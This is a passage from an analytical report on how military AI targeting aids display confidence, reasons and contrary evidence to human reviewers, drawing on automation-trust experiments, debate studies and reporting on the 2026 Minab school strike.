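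Pilots who saw the updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work.

That last finding makes the result harder to apply to targeting. A pilot who responds wrongly feels the aircraft behave badly and may have time to try something else, but a reviewer can't take back a strike. Many of the pilots also reported that they always disagreed with low-confidence advice, even though some of it was correct (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*).

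### Students and drones

Tatasciore and colleagues ran an experiment with 131 undergraduates, using a task they designed with advice from the Australian military. Each student completed 200 missions, choosing in each one which of two uncrewed vehicles to send to a search area. Software recommended one vehicle and was wrong a quarter of the time. The student had 25 seconds to accept the recommendation or pick the other vehicle, and then found out which was right.

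About half of the students also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they had learned in training meant 90 percent and 60 percent. The researchers made both figures exactly true, so these students had a perfectly calibrated score that varied from case to case, which real targeting software may never provide.

Showing the confidence level made no overall difference to students' decisions. Students who saw it rejected 72 percent of the wrong recommendations and accepted 89 percent of the right ones, compared with 73 and 88 percent for students who didn't see it. Showing it did change their behaviour, but the change is visible only when the cases are split by confidence level.

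| Students who saw the confidence level | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that were right | 60% | 90% |
| Catch rate | 74% | 64% |
| False rejection rate | 13% | 9% |
| Average time taken for a correct decision | 12.0 seconds | 10.3 seconds |

The students evidently used the label, since they were slower and more sceptical when it read "somewhat". But that label barely improved their catch rate, which was 74 percent, against 73 percent for students who saw no label. The "highly confident" label made them less careful and lowered the rate to 64 percent. This had little effect on the average only because few of the wrong recommendations were marked "highly confident".

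The researchers had also thought that a low score might prompt people to study the software's reasoning at the right moments. In half of the missions, the screen showed how the software had scored each vehicle, so an attentive student could spot the mistake. This display helped students accept more of the correct advice but, as in many of the explanation trials, did not help them catch more mistakes. Adding the confidence level did not help them catch more either. Regulators who required targeting software to show both its reasons and its confidence therefore could not assume that one would make the other more effective.

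The participants were students with an average age of 20, and the stakes were course credit and up to 30 Australian dollars. Trained analysts might use the score better. But the students received feedback after every mission, which people who review targets rarely get.

### Advice from newer AI

Later studies have tended to separate whether a confidence score helps people judge when to trust a system from whether it helps them make better decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Working alone, the people and the model were about equally accurate. The confidence score helped people match their trust to the model's reliability in each case, but the joint decisions of people and model did not clearly improve. The researchers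 suggested that better decisions also depend on whether people have enough knowledge that the model lacks to make up for its errors.

Telling people a system's overall accuracy can have surprisingly little effect on their decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that the AI had been right about 76 percent of the time. After seeing its answer, they were right only 49.8 percent of the time, so most of them would probably have done better by copying it. When the AI also gave explanations, their accuracy was 48.8 percent. Each extra point of confidence in their own answer beforehand lowered the odds that they would adopt a conflicting answer from the AI by about 42 percent. A published accuracy rate for Maven might therefore influence a reviewer less than her existing confidence in her own judgment.

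Language models can express doubt in words. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, asked 404 people medical questions and gave some of the participants answers from a fictional AI search engine. When those answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and were more accurate, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker, statistically insignificant effects. This is one of the more encouraging results for disclosure, though people still accepted some wrong answers.

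Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people overestimated how often a model's answers were right when they read its ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at judging which answers were correct. However, participants did not have to act on the answers. The benefit also depended on the model's internal confidence being informative, so a chatbot that always hedges, or hedges at random, would not help a reviewer.

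Two recent experiments on strike decisions suggest that soldiers may not trust software too much, although most of this research assumes that people do. Shereshevsky (2026), *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes the study, which he conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Its abstract appears in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*. The 2,015 Israeli military personnel who took part were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if they expected many civilian casualties. More detailed information removed the difference. The experiments did not test a confidence score, but if reviewers start out distrustful, a low score might lead them to reject many correct recommendations, as the pilots did.

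### When a score can help

A confidence score seems to improve decisions only if it is calibrated, it differs between cases, and people have other information to combine it with.

Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence*, found that confidence scores that were too high or too low for the AI's actual accuracy led people to rely on it at the wrong times, and that people had difficulty detecting this miscalibration. Telling them about it helped them detect it, but they then trusted the AI too little, and their decisions did not improve. Warning users that a targeting system's scores are badly calibrated is therefore a poor substitute for fixing the scores.

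A confidence score that is always about the same gives a reviewer only the software's accuracy rate, which she could learn from the manual. A score that varies between targets becomes useful when she has evidence of her own. Suppose she sees something in the footage of the white van that is five times as likely if the van is harmless as if it carries missiles. She should take the odds that the van carries missiles, based on the software's score, and divide them by five.

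| Calibrated score | Odds that it is a missile carrier | Odds after her own evidence | Probability after her own evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.5 to 1 | 0.3 to 1 | 23% |
| 0.87 | 6.7 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 | 57% |
| 0.98 | 49 to 1 | 9.8 to 1 | 91% |

The same doubt should lead a reviewer to reject the first recommendation but barely affect their view of the third. A reviewer who understood the scores well would behave roughly this way, though nobody expects them to do the arithmetic in 20 seconds.

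The calculation works only if her evidence is independent of the software's. Film from a second camera would count in full, but a doubt about the same blurred image should count for less. The census experiment may have shown so little improvement because people there had little information that the model didn't already use.

If a reviewer has no evidence of her own, she can use a calibrated confidence score only to choose a cutoff, which software can apply without her. Reviewers checking people flagged from their phone records are close to this situation.

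### Percentages, counts, words and ranges

The way an aid presents its uncertainty has mattered less than one might expect. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley tested whether the format of an aid's cues helped people combine its judgement with their own. Participants decided whether blue or orange dots dominated an image. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, the aid's certainty appeared as a numerical rating, a percentage or a likelihood ratio such as 39:1, and none of these formats made people use the aid better.

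A likelihood ratio has a theoretical advantage because it separates the evidence in the picture from how common the target is. But the reviewer has to know the base rate and use it to convert the ratio into a probability herself, which most people do badly.

Showing confidence as counts may make it easier to interpret. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage showed in 1995 that people solved Bayesian reasoning problems more often when the numbers came as counts of cases instead of probabilities. Counts also make designers be more specific. A screen can show "87 percent" without explanation, but "87 out of 100" leads readers to ask what the 100 are, and the answer might be "vehicles photographed in open desert last year".

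Confidence levels take less effort to read as words than as numbers. Tatasciore and colleagues chose "somewhat" and "highly" confident for this reason, but acknowledged that users may misunderstand where one category ends and the next begins. They avoided the problem by teaching every student what the words meant. They also cite experiments in which alarms with an intermediate level, such as "potentially too high", worked better than alarms that could only show "ok" or "too high". "High confidence" already has a different meaning in an intelligence headquarters, so using the phrase in targeting software would confuse people there even if the software were well calibrated.

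The way a system is introduced can change how people interpret its stated confidence. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009), 41 people looked for targets with an aid that was described as either an "expert" or a "novice" and stated 75, 50 or 25 percent confidence. They were most willing to follow the aid when it was described as an expert and stated high confidence. Contractors have a strong incentive to present their products as experts.

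Software can give its confidence as a range to show doubt about the score itself. *Ambiguous Reliability and the Weight of Advice*, a registered trial, will test how people respond to such a range. Participants will estimate the calories in photographed meals and receive an AI's estimate. Some will be told that the AI is accurate in 80 of 100 cases, and others that it is accurate in 65 to 95 of 100. The expected accuracy is the same, but the researchers predict that people will rely less on the AI when they see the range. If they are right, an army could make its reviewers more cautious by stating its uncertainty honestly, although the reviewers would presumably also reject more real targets.

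A range is particularly useful when a system has too little evidence to decide between labels. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* argues that identification software should convey ambiguity and ignorance to the user along with uncertainty. The model it applies can assign belief to a group of labels without dividing it among them. For the van, software might assign 0.5 to "missile carrier", 0.1 to "delivery van" and 0.4 to "one or the other, undecided". The chance that it is a missile carrier is then between 50 and 90 percent. A program that had to show one number would usually split the undecided 0.4 equally and display 70 percent, and the reviewer would not know that 40 percent of the belief was undecided.

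Where the uncertainty is displayed also matters, as the combat identification experiments found. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness* describes two ways of showing uncertainty about machine-recognised targets on a military map, either with a label beside each target or with a dot that shows details when the user hovers over it. Hovering keeps a crowded map readable, but a reviewer who is in a hurry or already believes the identification may never see the uncertainty.

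### When a score becomes a rule

Once a screen shows a number, commanders will be tempted to set a cutoff. The arithmetic behind one is simple. Let *p* be the probability that a recommendation is right, *W* the harm of approving a wrong target and *M* the harm of rejecting a right one. Approving carries an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *W*, and rejecting one of *p* × *M*. Approval does less harm when

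*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

If a wrong strike is four times as bad as a missed target, the cutoff for striking is 80 percent, and a van with a calibrated score of 0.87 passes. If a wrong strike is 19 times as bad, the cutoff is 95 percent, and the van fails. Whoever sets the cutoff is therefore deciding how much a civilian's life is worth compared with a military gain, and applying that decision to every case. The law requires the judgement to fit the particular attack, and a missile about to be fired at a city may deserve a very different cutoff from a truck parked in a village.

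Cutoffs can still help, depending on how an army uses them. In the drone experiment, 75 of every 100 recommendations were right and 25 were wrong. The table roughly compares four possible policies, using the rates at which the students caught wrong recommendations and rejected right ones. It assumes that people would behave the same way under each policy.

| Policy | Right recommendations approved | Wrong recommendations approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
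|---|---|---|---|
| People review everything | 67 | 7.0 | 9% |
| People review only "highly confident" recommendations, and the rest are dropped | 41 | 1.8 | 4% |
| The army approves all "highly confident" recommendations and drops the rest | 45 | 5.0 | 10% |
| The army approves all "highly confident" recommendations and people review the rest | 71 | 10.2 | 13% |

The safest policy uses the score as a minimum, so a recommendation must pass the cutoff and then a human review. It loses more than a third of the real targets. The most dangerous of the four policies is also the most productive, and it sounds responsible because it reserves human review for uncertain cases. Gillibrand's bill, which asks for procedures to send uncertain or anomalous outputs to further human review, could encourage an army to adopt a similar policy. No one would then review the errors that the software is confident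 about.

People can adopt a confidence cutoff without being ordered to. The pilots who always disagreed with low-confidence advice had set their own cutoff, as has a reviewer who approves anything above 0.9. A formal cutoff can also change under pressure for more targets, as officers said happened with Lavender.

A fixed cutoff also works only if a given score always means the same thing. The recalibration described earlier lowered the van's score from 0.87 to 0.67 with no change to the picture. Under a rule that approves anything above 0.80, the van would be a target before the software update but not after it.

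Some cutoffs never appear on the screen. Eli Talbert argues in *The Triage Trap*, a 2026 commentary for War on the Rocks, that AI-enabled workflows can determine which options a commander gets to consider before she weighs any of them. A cutoff on labels can have the same effect. The model gave the white van a score of 0.117 for "delivery van". If the screen hid every label below 0.20, the reviewer would see only "missile carrier" and could not tell that there had been a second candidate.

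## Showing the evidence against a recommendation

The model had evaluated the "delivery van" label before the cutoff hid it, but it never processed the film of the van unloading pipes, so no score could take the film into account. Contrary evidence is information like this that makes a recommendation less likely to be right. It also includes the fact that nobody did a check that could have exposed a mistake.

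Contrary evidence is different from low confidence. A system can give a building a perfectly calibrated 95 percent probability of being a barracks while another table in the same database lists a school at that address. About five in every 100 buildings with that score are not barracks, and the school entry is a good reason to think that this is one of them. A blurred photograph, by contrast, lowers the score without giving any reason to think that the building is harmless.

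### Conflicts, civilians, gaps and rival explanations

Four kinds of contrary evidence matter most in targeting, and each calls for a different response.

| Kind | In the van case | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting sources | Software on a roadside camera labelled the same van "delivery van" an hour earlier | Compare the two pictures and decide which is better |
| Signs of civilian use | Two children climb out of the back | Ask whether the label is wrong and, if it is right, whom else a missile would kill |
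| Stale or missing data | The last report of launchers on this road is five weeks old, and nobody has searched the second camera's film | Order the search or send a drone |
| Rival explanation | A builder's van carrying pipes would look the same from above | Look for something that a builder would do and a missile crew would not |

A house can be a command post and also have a family living in it, so signs of civilian use may count against the attack even when the label is right.

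Rival explanations are the hardest counter-evidence to show because they dispute none of the facts. On 29 August 2021, American analysts followed a white Toyota around Kabul for about eight hours and watched men load it with containers, which the analysts took for explosives. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group, and his colleagues said the containers held water. The drone strike that followed killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Everything the analysts had seen was consistent with an aid worker's day, but they interpreted each new observation as further evidence of a bomb plot. The Air Force general who reviewed the strike attributed it partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and favour evidence for what one already believes.

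### How a system could find contrary evidence

The simplest method is to compare a target's coordinates with a list of protected sites such as schools and hospitals, like the American military's "no-strike" lists. The check works only if the list is right and reaches the people who need it. In October 2015 an American gunship killed 42 people at a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The hospital was on the list, but the crew had taken off without loading the list. A list compiled from the same database as the targets will repeat that database's errors, so a commercial map or a ministry's register of schools would be a better check.

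A system can also put a date beside each source, provided it is the date of the observation. An analyst who confirms a file from a ten-year-old photograph may give the file today's date, and the reviewer would then see what appears to be a current record of a building that nobody had looked at for ten years.

Software could search for reports that contradict a target's label. If a building is labeled a barracks, for example, a language model could read everything filed about that location and quote the lines that would be surprising if the label were correct. It would find only what is in the databases it can reach, so the screen should list the ones it searched.

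A search that finds no evidence against a target is useful only if it would probably have found such evidence had there been any. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a building is civilian. If a search would find signs of civilian use at 80 percent of civilian buildings and never at military ones, finding nothing cuts that chance to about 2 percent. If it would find signs at only 10 percent of civilian buildings, the chance falls to about 9 percent. If nobody searched, it stays at 10 percent. A screen that displays "no contrary evidence" in all three cases will mislead the reviewer in the last two.

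Another option is to use a second model to challenge the recommendation. Engineers could train it separately, so that it might disagree with the first, or instruct a language model to make the best case against every recommendation. If a separately trained model usually agrees, its disagreement gives the reviewer useful information, but a model instructed to object will do so even when the target is real.

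### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller argued that decision-support systems should often stop recommending an answer and explaining it, because people given a recommendation either accept or ignore it without thinking much about the evidence. In his alternative, "evaluative AI", the person proposes a hypothesis and the system shows the evidence for and against it. A reviewer could ask about "missile carrier", then "builder's van", and compare the evidence on each.

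One way to build such a display uses the weight of evidence, a measure associated with the statistician I. J. Good. It compares how likely a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis *h* is true with how likely it is if *h* is false:

weight = log₂ [ P(evidence | *h*) / P(evidence | not *h*) ]

Each positive unit doubles the odds of the hypothesis, and each negative unit halves them. For the hypothesis that the van is a missile carrier, the display might show these figures, which are invented.

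| Evidence | How likely if it is a carrier, compared with if it isn't | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Long cylinder on the roof | 16 times | +4 |
| Parked beside a site used for launches last week | 4 times | +2 |
| Filmed unloading pipes at a building site | 1/64 | −6 |

If one in ten such vehicles on this road is a carrier, the starting odds are 1 to 9. The first two rows multiply the odds by 64, which raises the probability to 88 percent. The pipes then divide the odds by 64, which brings the probability back to 10 percent. Adding the weights assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent.

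In targeting, evaluative AI can replace only part of the process. A drone may film thousands of vehicles in a day, and software that picks out one white van for a person to examine has already made a suggestion. Miller's approach therefore fits the review of a possible target better than the search for one. Even then, the reviewer would know that the software had selected the van.

### Competing hypotheses and red teams

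Intelligence agencies have tried for decades to make analysts consider the evidence against their conclusions. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts list every plausible explanation across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side. They mark whether each item is consistent with each explanation and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. The method's best insight is that evidence consistent with every explanation doesn't help analysts choose between them. For example, a cylinder on a vehicle's roof is consistent with a missile carrier, a builder's van and a decoy, so it can't show which of them the vehicle is.

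The method has done poorly in tests. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just been trained in it with others from the same cohort who had not. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its conclusions were slightly less accurate. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) studied the written work of 50 analysts and found that those trained in the method skipped some of its steps. The evidence on whether it reduced confirmation bias was mixed.

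A statistical correction worked much better. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaging them across analysts, cut the average error by 61 percent. An army with two spare analysts might therefore gain more by asking both for independent judgements than by training either to fill in a grid.

A red team is a group that an organisation sets up to challenge its own plans or beliefs. Controlled tests of red teams are scarce, and their history shows that organisations can ignore their correct warnings. Israeli military intelligence has kept a devil's advocate office since the surprise attack of 1973. According to Israeli press reports, its head warned in the weeks before 7 October 2023 that Hamas might start a conflict, and commanders did not act on it. In experiments, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that a person assigned to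 disagree improved a group's thinking less than one who really disagreed. Groups may discount an objection if they know that somebody was assigned to make it.

### Two-sided advice in experiments

The closest test of a panel showing both sides is *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness—Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (Si and colleagues, 2024). In this study, 80 online workers judged whether factual claims were true. Some read a language model's explanation of its verdict, while others read two explanations from the model, one arguing that the claim was true and one arguing that it was false.

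| | One-sided explanation | Both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate (right when the model's verdict was wrong) | 35% | 56% |
| False rejection rate (wrong when the model's verdict was right) | 13% | 27% |
| Overall accuracy | 74% | 69% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The last row is calculated from the published averages. Seeing both sides made people much more likely to reject a wrong verdict, but also twice as likely to reject a right one. Their ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones hardly changed. One-sided explanations make people more likely to accept advice, and two-sided explanations seem to undo that. An army that fears wrong strikes more than missed targets might still want two-sided explanations, though it could get much the same effect by telling reviewers to be stricter.

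In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) found a similar effect from second opinions. When every AI recommendation came with one, people accepted less wrong advice but also rejected more correct advice, whether the second opinion came from a person or another model. When people could choose whether to ask a person for one, they sometimes avoided rejecting more correct advice. In a study using fake hotel reviews, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2024) found that showing people an opposing model's prediction and explanation reduced overreliance without lowering their overall accuracy.

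Chiang and colleagues (2024) gave groups a chatbot that acted as devil's advocate. They found some evidence that groups relied on an AI's advice more appropriately when the chatbot argued against that advice, and people didn't find the work much harder with it. This is encouraging for targeting cells, where several people may discuss a strike, but it is only one experiment.

The largest gains come from debates, in which two advisers argue for different answers and a person who can't see the full source decides between them. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023), human debaters argued about a story that the judge had not read. Judges were right 84 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent when they heard from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters, and human judges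 were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for people who saw no arguments. Rahman and colleagues (2025) reported that debates between AI advisers improved people's judgement of claims about COVID-19 and climate change by about 10 percent compared with a single adviser.

An earlier experiment suggests why some of these formats work. Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave people one written argument for the correct answer and one for an incorrect answer. This did not improve accuracy, but showing people relevant extracts from the text did. The debaters in the later experiments could also quote the story, and software checked that the quotations were real. Judges may therefore have benefited mainly from seeing the right passages, which the other side had an incentive to find. In the van case, the equivalent of such a passage would be the film of the pipes rather than a paragraph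 arguing that the van might be civilian.

Evaluative AI has had fewer tests. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate house prices and showed them the evidence for and against each possible price band. These participants made more accurate decisions than people who got a recommendation and relied less on the AI, but they also rejected slightly more good advice. Estimating house prices is an easy test of the idea, because the relevant evidence is in the data and there are few possible answers.

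### Doubt that isn't worth having

One objection to these proposals is that a system built to find doubts will invent them. If a second model raises doubts about every target, the reviewer learns nothing from their presence and has to judge how good they are. Language models can write a plausible case against striking a real missile carrier as easily as against striking a plumber's van. An enemy could also plant contrary evidence, for example by filming pipes being unloaded from a launcher. Limiting the panel to dated facts with a link to the source, and leaving it empty when a search finds none, would remove most of the invented doubts but not the planted evidence.

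The panel also takes time to read, and reviewers may learn to dismiss it. Hospitals have long had this problem with computerized drug safety alerts. A review by van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) found that doctors overrode 49 to 96 percent of them. Many of the alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so overriding them was often the right decision.

Warnings are more useful the less often they appear on sound targets. Suppose an army has 1,000 proposed targets, 20 of them wrong, and checking each one that carries a warning takes half an hour.

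| | Warning that the file is old | Warning that a source contradicts the label |
|---|---|---|
| Targets with the warning | 600 | 30 |
| Wrong targets among them | 18 | 14 |
| Share of warnings that point to a wrong target | 3% | 47% |
| Time to check them all | 300 hours | 15 hours |

The warning about old files covers more of the wrong targets, but commanders will soon learn to ignore it, because ignoring it is right 97 percent of the time. The warning about a contradiction misses six of the wrong targets, but somebody might act on it.

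A more basic objection is that software can flag only the gaps its designers anticipated, such as a missing date or a database it failed to reach. It cannot list a report filed in a system they had never heard of. A screen full of caveats may even make the reviewer think she has seen every reason for doubt.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the strike happened at about 10:45 in the morning. Iranian state media said 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, while Amnesty International counted 156 deaths, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

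The school building had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base. People briefed on the preliminary investigation told The New York Times (2026) that officers at Central Command drew up the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Most of what is publicly known about the cause comes from anonymous officials like these.

Evidence that the building was a school had existed for years. Satellite pictures from 2016 showed that it had a separate entrance and was fenced off from the base. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, adds that commercial images from 2018 showed painted structures, a football field and markings for children's games. Pictures from December 2025, two months before the strike, showed dozens of people apparently playing in the yard, according to Antena 3's *Culisele atacului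 american*, a Romanian account of CNN's reporting.

In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to classify the site as a Guard facility. The reports differ on how explicit the note was. The Free Press Journal describes observations about modifications to the site, whereas Straight Arrow News implies that the analyst had noticed a school behind a fence. A note about a school would have been harder for a reviewer to overlook than one about a new wall.

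CNN reported in July that alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform had marked intelligence on some Iranian targets as years out of date and in need of re-verification, and that commanders set the alerts aside. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, writes that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets before fixed sites. According to Antena 3, a senior officer had to approve any target with such an alert before it could go on the strike list. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that two of CNN's sources said commanders overrode the alerts for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

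Officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg in September that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the strike.

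The two accounts are consistent only if they describe different people. Lower-ranking staff, who may never have seen the alert, could have been waiting for Maven to find the problem, but commanders who had seen the alert and overridden it were not.

There is no public finding that AI caused the error. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* notes that there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself, and Military Times reported that former military officials had told Semafor humans were to blame. People can still rely too much on software that works as designed. The Pentagon's report might settle how much overreliance contributed. Central Command received a version in April, but in mid-October Bloomberg reported that Defense Secretary Hegseth's advisers meant to hold it until after the elections of 3 November at the earliest, according to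 Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

### What a disclosure would have changed in Minab

Showing the system's reasons would probably have changed nothing. A faithful explanation would have been that the database listed the site as a Guard facility. A confidence score based on that record would have been high, and sharpening the old imagery of the building would not have lowered it.

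Showing the age of the data appears to have been tried. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* notes that targeting platforms can flag the age of data and prompt further checks, and treats the use of old data as a preventable failure to configure the system. If CNN's sources are right, there was such a flag and senior officers overrode it. This is the strongest evidence from a real war against relying on disclosure alone, although it comes from anonymous accounts.

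The alert was also weak because many targets on the list had similarly old files. An officer who saw the same alert on target after target could not tell the school from the barracks. A line reading "fence and separate entrance since 2016, playground markings since 2018" would have applied to very few targets. It would also have been harder to override, because the officer would have been approving a strike on an apparent school instead of another target with an old file.

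The existing systems could not have produced that line from the 2019 note. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database. A rule requiring software to display the contrary evidence it holds would not have helped, because the note wasn't in the targeting database, but a list of checks that nobody had made might have helped. If staff expected Maven to catch stale intelligence, the words "no image from the past year examined" would have corrected that belief, and a new satellite picture would have shown the school.

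Someone would still have needed the time and authority to order the picture. Maven had cut work that used to take staff hours to minutes, and the pace of the opening strikes left little time for checks. No member of the Pentagon's civilian harm teams reviewed the site, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. These specialists' work included mapping where civilians were, which is a way for people to look for evidence against a target. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that American forces had also come to rely on several intelligence sources and on confirming that a target was lawful before approving a strike. Confirmation requires a planner to show that a building is still a base, so the absence of warnings isn't enough.

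In Minab, disclosure did at least let investigators and journalists ask who had overridden the alerts. According to Crust News, a UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime and that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence", a finding the State Department rejected.

Palantir has since added a function to Maven meant to find contrary evidence. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it can "re-review underlying intelligence to identify factors that would disqualify a target" and has already found some anomalies. Palantir has published no figures on how many wrong targets the function catches or how many sound ones it wrongly flags. The function could have found the 2019 note only if someone had first connected Maven to the system that held the note.

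## What changes under combat conditions

Most participants in the experiments on explanations, confidence scores and two-sided advice were online workers, students or doctors. They were not deciding whether to kill anyone, and no enemy was trying to mislead the software. A few researchers have set tasks closer to targeting, and some have recruited cadets or serving personnel.

### Experiments with military tasks

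The largest of these studies, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy. Participants learned to tell them apart by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still being tested. The advice was right or wrong at random in both cases.

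People changed their answer in 23 percent of the cases where they received advice. The advice was random and there were only two possible answers, so it must have contradicted them about half the time, which means they gave way in nearly half of the disagreements. The predicted chance of changing an answer was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. The study counted good and bad changes alike, so it measures how readily people defer, not how often they catch the AI's mistakes.

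Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier pictures, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. Among trials in which the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8 and 18 percent after adjusting for practice scores and other differences. The cadets may still have been better at recognising aircraft than the adjustment captures, because five practice pictures are a crude measure of skill. Cadets were right on 77 percent of the practice pictures, while the public was right on 52 percent, hardly better than guessing.

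The cadets also took more notice of how the researchers described the adviser. They changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when told it had been extensively tested and 4.6 percent when told it had not. A disclosure requirement depends on reviewers responding to such information, but in this experiment the description did not help the cadets judge the advice, which was equally unreliable in both cases.

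Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that distrust of the AI was more common than overreliance. That figure is probably much too high, because the analysis seems to include trials where the correct advice matched the cadet's first answer, leaving nothing to reject. It covers 516 trials for the cadets, roughly the number of easy trials in which they received any AI advice. Distrust can still be dangerous. In Kahn and colleagues' account of the *Vincennes* disaster, the ship's combat system correctly identified the airliner as civilian and the crew rejected the identification.

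In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found much more deference. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight images flash past, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to recall how it had been marked. A robot that had warned them it could make mistakes then agreed or disagreed at random before they decided whether to fire a missile.

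| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Correct at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, people did worse than chance after the robot contradicted them. They had no deadline, and the researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children. The participants were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task was not meant to resemble real target identification.

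Clearer pictures may reduce overreliance. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (2026), Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues had participants in simulated battles choose whether to shoot, with or without software that labelled what was on the screen. The labels made no significant difference in simple situations where people were confident of what they saw. Holbrook's participants were often unsure, and in his first experiment those who gave way to the robot had rated their confidence beforehand at about 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who did not. The studies differ too much for a strict comparison, but the pattern fits the idea that people resist wrong advice when they can check it themselves. If so, the laboratory findings on overreliance probably apply more to decisions about a man flagged from his phone records than to decisions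 about a van in a sharp picture.

None of these four studies tested explanations. The Israeli experiments on strike decisions did, and they are the most realistic of the group because the researchers rebuilt the interface of an actual targeting system. According to the abstract of *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which Schneier reprints, explainable features made personnel less averse to the software's recommendations and led to "more thoughtful evaluations". The abstract doesn't report how often personnel caught the software's mistakes, so the extra recommendations they accepted may not have been right.

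### Time

Reviewers in battle may have no time to read an explanation. Writing from the US Army War College in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff expect a war against a major power to produce thousands of targets a day, many of them able to strike first. One satellite pass could leave analysts with a long queue of detections, and a launcher could fire or drive away while it waits for review.

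Suppose software flags 600 vehicles at once and ten analysts share the work. The table compares three screens.

| What the screen shows | Time per vehicle | Vehicles reviewed in 20 minutes | Time to clear the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 30 seconds | 400 | 30 minutes |
| Label and reasons for every vehicle | 50 seconds | 240 | 50 minutes |
| Label, plus a line of contrary evidence for the 30 vehicles that have any | 30 seconds, or 50 for those 30 | About 387 | 31 minutes |

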